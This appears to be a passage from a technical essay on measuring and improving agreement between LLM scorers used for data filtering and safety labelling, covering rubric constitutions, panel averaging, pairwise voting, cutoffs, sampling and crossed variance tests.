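GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the general-purpose models, improved but stayed well behind the rest. In 93% of the cases where its overall label differed from Opus's, it had flagged a harmless conversation. It reacted to harmful keywords but did not apply the exclusions that followed them, so it treated the names of fictional characters as real targets. The fairly small gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which was built to read a supplied policy, mostly kept pace with the larger models, so size is not the only limit. A developer with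 a long rubric should still check that a cheap scorer can apply it.

The figures per 1,000 make the constitutions look somewhat better than they are. For harassment, the 200 suspected conversations represent 0.88% of traffic, so disagreement on all 200 would add only 8.8 per 1,000. GPT-5.4 Mini's 22.9 per 1,000 with the paragraph definition must therefore include at least 14 ordinary conversations, and the constitution removed nearly all disagreement on those. The remaining 0.4 per 1,000 corresponds to about nine of the 200 suspected conversations. If each model flagged 150 of the 200, nine disagreements would give a Jaccard index of 0.94. If each flagged only 16, the fewest harassment positives Berlin and Swanda report, the index would be about 0.56. Berlin and Swanda also labelled each conversation only once per definition, so the noise floor is unknown.

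A constitution raises agreement between scorers only if they all use the same one. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 apply six definitions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models. For non-violent crime, disagreement between definitions ranged from 209 to 587 per 1,000. Two teams that each write 300 careful lines about respect could label borderline cases in opposite ways. Nobody appears to have tested how much paraphrasing such a long document changes the labels.

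### Agreement bought by narrowing the question

A rubric can also raise agreement by covering less of what it is meant to measure. Berlin and Swanda's first harassment constitution required a real target, hostile personal intent and sustained targeting, and it excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench it wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cases but missed 65% of the cases that human labellers counted as harassment. Of the 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. Several rounds of small edits cut the miss rate to 48%.

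A rubric revision can raise agreement while making the filter miss text it was meant to remove. If a developer replaced "How much respect does this text show?" with "Does this text contain a word from the following list of slurs?", nearly every scorer would give the same answer under any wording, but the filter would keep a courteous essay arguing that disabled people should not be allowed to vote. Any report of higher agreement after a rubric revision should therefore also give the share of independently labelled examples that the revised rubric still catches.

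Berlin and Swanda found their gaps by comparing models from different developers and tracing each disagreement to the passage that failed to settle it. This method can't reveal a gap that every model fills in the same wrong way, as happened when the two models that scored coding agents' instruction files missed the same relevant files.

### Averaging several scorers

Averaging helps because scorers' individual errors partly cancel. Suppose each scorer's rating, rescaled to a variance of 1, is the sum of a part that all scorers share, with variance ρ, and a part of its own, with variance 1 − ρ. Any two scorers then correlate at ρ. The average of k scorers keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the individual parts by k, so its variance is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. Two panels with no member in common have a covariance of ρ, and their correlation is

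ρ ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. With a pairwise correlation of 0.7, two separate panels of three correlate at 2.1/2.4 = 0.875. Under the normal model, that raises the shared fraction from about 47% to 65% when each filter keeps 10% of documents, and from 27% to 49% when each keeps 1%. At the 10% cutoff, panels of five would share 72% of their selections, but panels would need about 42 members each to share 90%.

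The formula can also be used to find how many raters are needed to reach a target reliability. *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing benchmark for language models, uses it this way to set the number of raters per drawing. In earlier data on human ratings of creativity, two raters' scores correlated at only 0.39. At that correlation, averaging the scores of five raters would give a reliability of at least 0.75.

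For a value filter, the averaging happens before distillation, so a developer pays for three scores only on documents in the labelled sample. Running the distilled classifier over the corpus costs the same as usual. Averaging also reduces ties, because the mean of three ratings on a five-point scale can take 13 values.

The choice of what to average matters as much as the number of scores averaged. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the variance in scores within one filter comes from differences between documents that are consistent across scorers and wordings. Another 15% comes from scorer-specific differences in how particular documents are rated, 5% from wording-specific differences, and 10% from run-to-run noise. Two teams use different scorers and different wordings, and each team averages in one of these ways.

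| What each team averages | Correlation between teams | Shared fraction when each keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 47% |
| Ten runs of one prompt | 0.77 | 53% |
| Five wordings, one scorer | 0.80 | 56% |
| Three scorers, a different wording for each | 0.875 | 65% |

Three scores from three models raise agreement more than ten from one model, because rerunning a prompt removes only random variation between runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated the corresponding limit for models that write code. It found intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, meaning that 59% to 95% of the variance was between tasks, which reruns cannot reduce. The majority vote over five wordings in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* and the fixed checklist in RULERS likewise address one scorer's sensitivity to wording but not differences between scorers.

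*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares scoring designs on 141 items from a safety benchmark. Using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error of the benchmark's average by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single prompt and judge. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeat runs cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the single-prompt, single-judge cost.

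### What a larger panel cannot fix

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that scorers are interchangeable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses it to project the reliability of a five-judge panel, but treats the result as an upper bound because the judges come from different developers and do not meet that assumption.

Panels also share mistakes. If n judges make errors that correlate at ρ on average, their combined vote carries as much independent evidence as

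n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges with unrelated errors. However large n gets, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth about two independent ones, with a ceiling near 2.6, and that the first five supplied 90% of the gain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) put a panel of ten open models at 3.51. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6. Errors there correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a model from a new family added more than a new prompt did.

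These ceilings limit accuracy but not overlap. Two panels that make the same mistakes will keep the same wrong documents, and their overlap will rise with every added judge even after their accuracy has stopped improving. Adding judges therefore keeps making the corpus more reproducible, but after about five it does little to bring the corpus closer to what the rubric's author had in mind. Measuring the remaining errors requires human labels.

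### Voting on pairs of documents

Scorers that use different scales are awkward to average. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MuRating*, avoided the problem by counting preferences. They sampled 300,000 pairs of English documents and scored them with four methods: GPT-4o, an open model prompted to judge quality, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the DCLM classifier. For each pair they recorded the share of the four that rated document A above document B. They then trained a model to give every document a single score s such that

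P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. The paper describes the procedure as a majority vote, although the training target distinguishes a 3–1 split from a 4–0 one. Adding a point to all of a rater's scores changes none of its preferences, so differences in leniency have no effect. But a rater's slight preference for A counts as much as a strong one.

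Chen, Guo and colleagues used the combined score to pick 200 billion tokens from 1.5 trillion and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on them. The model averaged 51.23 on twelve English benchmarks. Models trained on the single raters' selections scored between 47.82 and 50.23, and one trained on 50% more data, selected at random, scored 48.70. The experiment shows that combining raters made a somewhat better filter, but not that a second panel of four would have chosen the same text.

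They counted one overlap directly, between two versions of their multilingual rater, one trained with extra pairs to keep its scores consistent across languages and one without. On a sample of 10,000 texts, the two versions shared 92% of their top tenth, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99 under the normal model. Both versions learned from the same votes, so the 92% reflects a change in training with the underlying judgements held fixed, whereas a reworded rubric would change the judgements too.

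Asking a language model to compare two documents may also give steadier results than asking it to score each one. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, ranked ten documents by writing style and compared their ranking with GPT-3.5-turbo's. Kendall's tau was 0.79 when the model compared pairs and 0.61 when it rated each document from 1 to 10. Across three runs, tau varied by 0.01 for pairs and 0.06 for ratings. This is weak evidence because it comes from ten documents and a model that is now obsolete, and newer scorers may rate single documents better. Comparing pairs also takes many model calls. Wettig and colleagues needed 250,000 pairs for each quality, and they presented every pair several times in both orders because models tend to favour a document based on its position.

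### Keeping what either scorer or both choose

A team with two scorers can keep every document that at least one of them selects (the union) or only those that both select (the intersection). Su and colleagues chose a form of union to miss fewer documents, as did Gao and colleagues for the instruction files. That reason does not address how either rule affects reproducibility.

Suppose two teams each have two scorers, every pair of the four scorers correlates at 0.7, and each scorer selects its top 10% of documents. The union of a team's two selections then contains 15.3% of the corpus, and the intersection contains 4.7%. The table compares, under the normal model, these unions and intersections with the alternatives that keep the same number of documents.

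| Share of corpus each team keeps | One scorer | Union or intersection of two | Average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3% | 52% | 58% (union) | 63% |
| 4.7% | 39% | 47% (intersection) | 52% |

For kept sets of equal size, averaging scores and taking the intersection both raise the overlap between teams. Averaging raises it more because it uses how strongly each scorer rated a document, not only whether the document passed. Two teams that use the intersection share 47% of their kept documents, the same as two teams with one scorer each and a 10% cutoff, but they keep less than half as much data.

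The union and intersection are better suited to cases where one kind of error is worse than the other. A developer who wants to remove threats might drop any page that either scorer flags, and accept the loss of some harmless pages. This rule removes the union of the two removed sets, and so keeps the intersection of the two kept sets.

### Setting the cutoff by rank

Setting each filter's cutoff to keep the same share of documents removes differences in leniency, the easiest kind of disagreement to fix. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared ten reasoning models on rating and classification tasks. Measured leniency shifted by up to 56.1 percentage points when the model changed and by 28.9 when the prompt became more detailed, while accuracy rarely changed much.

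A developer can find the cutoff by scoring a random sample, which takes little work, but the standard then becomes relative to the source. A filter that always removes the worst 1% will remove harmless pages from a clean source and leave harmful ones in a bad source. A filter meant to exclude some kind of text altogether needs an absolute standard. To set one, the developer can have people label a few hundred documents near the boundary and adjust each scorer's cutoff to match their decisions.

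### Sampling in proportion to the score

Wettig and colleagues replaced the cutoff with a lottery in 2024. They rescaled their ratings to a variance of 1 and drew documents without replacement with probability proportional to

exp(s/τ),

where s is the document's rating and τ, the temperature, sets how much ratings matter. As τ approaches 0 the method keeps only the top-rated documents, and at very high τ it picks at random. At τ = 2, a document two standard deviations above average carries 2.7 times the weight of an average one. To carry out the draw, they used what is called the Gumbel trick. A computer adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each document's s/τ and keeps the documents with the highest totals.

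They selected 30 billion tokens from 260 billion in this way and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters. With ratings for educational value, the sampled data and the top-rated data both gave an average accuracy of 46.7% on ten tasks, compared with 44.9% for random selection. Sampling helped most on perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, which was 8.91 for sampled data, 10.59 for the top-rated documents and 8.96 for random selection. The top-rated documents seem to have left out too many kinds of text.

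Selecting documents by lottery lowers the overlap almost to chance. If a filter keeps 10% of documents at τ = 2, two independent draws using identical scores share only about 12% of the documents they keep, compared with 10% by chance. Two scorers that correlate at 0.7 also share about 12%, so the count of shared documents can't be used to tell a reworded rubric from an unchanged one. Comparing selection probabilities is more informative. For those two scorers, the smaller of each document's two selection probabilities, averaged over all documents and divided by the kept share, is 86%.

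Two teams could turn that 86% into actual shared documents by deriving each document's random number from its identifier, so that both filters add the same number to the same document. Most of the overlap would then come from the shared random numbers, just as a fixed rule for breaking ties inflates agreement. The method is still useful in a controlled experiment, because it keeps chance from changing the corpus when only the rubric should. Sampling also suits a developer who worries that one reworded sentence will replace half the corpus, because a small change in a document's score only slightly changes its chance of selection instead of moving it from certain inclusion to certain exclusion.

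### A crossed test of wording, scorer and rerun

A direct test needs one random sample of documents, drawn after deduplication from the corpus that the developer means to filter. Four scorer models from different developers could rate each document twice under each of six rubric wordings, giving 48 scores per document. This design is "crossed" because every scorer uses every wording.

Testing the wordings on one scorer would not be enough. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) split the variance of judges' scores by source. The judge accounted for 8.7%, the prompting strategy for 1.2% and the combination of the two for 5.6%. Prompting strategies differ from one another more than paraphrases do, but the size of the 5.6% share means a prompt that makes one model stricter may leave another unchanged.

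Rerunning one prompt can't replace testing several wordings, because reruns measure only the randomness of the model's output, as Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu also warns that three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. Even with six, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of leniency across wordings runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, if leniency is normally distributed.

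Before scoring, the developer has to check that the paraphrases call for the same judgement. Messing requires prompt variants to share the task or rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the way scores are read off. In his own study, four prompts explained 2.7% of the variance in his estimate on a multiple-choice exam. He excluded a fifth, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of its responses were cut off, and scoring these as wrong would have raised the share of variance explained to 70%.

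Rubrics with the same format can still use value words that differ in meaning, so people who did not write the rubric should also rate a few hundred of the documents under each wording. If their ratings shift between two wordings, that pair belongs in a separate comparison. The results would be easier to interpret alongside two deliberately extreme versions, one that changes only the line breaks and one that replaces "respect" with "kindness". A true paraphrase should change which documents are selected about as little as the first and much less than the second.

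### Splitting the variance

A standard model for crossed data writes each score as a sum of effects:

score = overall average + scorer + wording + scorer × wording + document + document × scorer + document × wording + document × scorer × wording + run-to-run error.

The terms that do not involve the document reflect leniency, and those that combine the document with another factor change the order of documents. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines two corresponding coefficients for a design that crosses models with prompts. Relative reliability leaves the leniency terms out of the error, so it suits a filter that keeps a fixed share of documents. Absolute reliability includes them, so it suits a filter with a fixed cutoff.

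In Messing's figures for the safety benchmark, differences between the judges' overall averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's result, and judges' differing views of particular items accounted for 16.7%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, and the interaction between wording and judge for 12.4%. A percentile filter would eliminate the variance from differences in overall averages. The other figures don't carry over directly, because they describe an average over 141 items, in which run-to-run noise nearly disappears, while a filter acts on one document at a time and is exposed to all of that noise.

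Once the developer has the variances, they predict the correlation between any two filters. Let V be the sum of the terms that involve the document, including run-to-run error. Two filters with the same scorer and different wordings correlate at

(document + document × scorer) ÷ V,

and two with the same wording and different scorers at

(document + document × wording) ÷ V.

With the invented shares from the averaging example, V is 1 and the normal model gives these shared fractions.

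| What differs between the two filters | Correlation | Each keeps 50% | Each keeps 10% | Each keeps 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 0.90 | 86% | 69% | 54% |
| Wording | 0.85 | 82% | 62% | 45% |
| Scorer | 0.75 | 77% | 51% | 32% |
| Wording and scorer | 0.70 | 75% | 47% | 27% |

The top row is the noise floor. The test should count real documents for every cell of such a table and compare the counts with the predictions. If the counts fall well below the predictions at 1% but match them at 50%, the scorers agree less about the best documents than about the rest, and a single correlation cannot summarise their agreement.

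A ratio makes the rows easier to compare. It is the paraphrase's overlap minus the chance level, divided by the noise floor minus the chance level, where the chance level equals the kept share. At a 10% kept share, the invented wording effect gives (62 − 10)/(69 − 10), or 88% of the attainable overlap, and the change of scorer gives 69%. For a filter that removes the worst documents, the same calculation applies to the removed set.

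### How many documents a 1% cutoff needs

If each filter keeps a share k of n sampled documents, the 95% confidence interval for the shared fraction s extends about

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / (nk))

on either side. The formula overstates the margin a little when both cutoffs come from the same sample. The interval is widest when s is 50%, which gives these sample sizes.

| Kept share | Documents for ±10 points | For ±5 points | For ±3 points |
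|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 3,800 | 10,700 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 | 106,700 |

A sample of about 38,400 documents gives a usable interval at 1%, because each selection then contains 384 documents. In the invented example, that is enough to distinguish the effect of changing the scorer (32% shared) from the noise floor (54% shared). The effect of rewording the rubric (45% shared) is harder to distinguish. If the errors in the 45% and 54% figures were independent, the margin for their difference would be about seven points, and the nine-point gap would only just exceed that margin. Reruns and paraphrases use the same documents, so their errors partly cancel, and the developer can measure the real margin by resampling the documents. Resampling whole websites is better, since pages from one site tend to get similar scores. Zhu resampled whole questions for the same reason.

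Scoring 38,400 documents 48 times would take 1.8 million calls. Running the full crossed design on only 2,000 documents takes 96,000 calls and is enough to divide the variance among its sources. The large sample then needs only five scoring runs: two with the original rubric, one with each of two paraphrases, and one with the original rubric and a second scorer. These add 192,000 calls.

Sampling mostly from documents that a small classifier predicts will score high would save compute, but it could make the result depend heavily on a few documents. If the classifier correlates at 0.8 with a scorer, about 23% of the scorer's top 1% lies outside the classifier's top 5%. Each of the few documents sampled from outside that 5% would then represent many others, as the unflagged instruction files did.

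### Before and after distillation

The corpus depends on the distilled classifier's scores, so the test has to measure overlap again after distillation. For each of the five versions, the developer trains a classifier on the same documents with the same recipe, changing only the labels. A sixth classifier, trained on the original labels with a different random seed, shows how much of the disagreement comes from randomness in training.

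These classifiers need little enough compute to run on ten million fresh documents. At a 1% kept share, each selection then holds 100,000 documents, and the sampling margin shrinks to 0.3 points. The remaining uncertainty comes from training the classifiers, and only more seeds can reduce it. Distillation could raise or lower the overlap, since a classifier adds its own errors and smooths out some of the scorer's.

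The training labels are likely to be the largest expense, since 38,400 documents include only a few hundred from the top 1%. Su and colleagues labelled 460,000 documents for each of their classifiers. Doing the same for five versions of a value rubric would cost five times the usual labelling bill, but the labelled sample would also give the overlap before distillation to within about 1.4 points when the filter keeps 1% of documents.

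After the counts, someone should read a random sample of the documents on which the filters disagree. Berlin and Swanda did this for some of the 191 disagreements that remained between three leading models under their constitutions. In most, each model had cited a different passage of the same document, and a human could settle the case only by deciding how suspicious to be. If a value filter's disputed pages are similar, adding scorers will not resolve them, and the rubric's author will have to choose which passage takes precedence.
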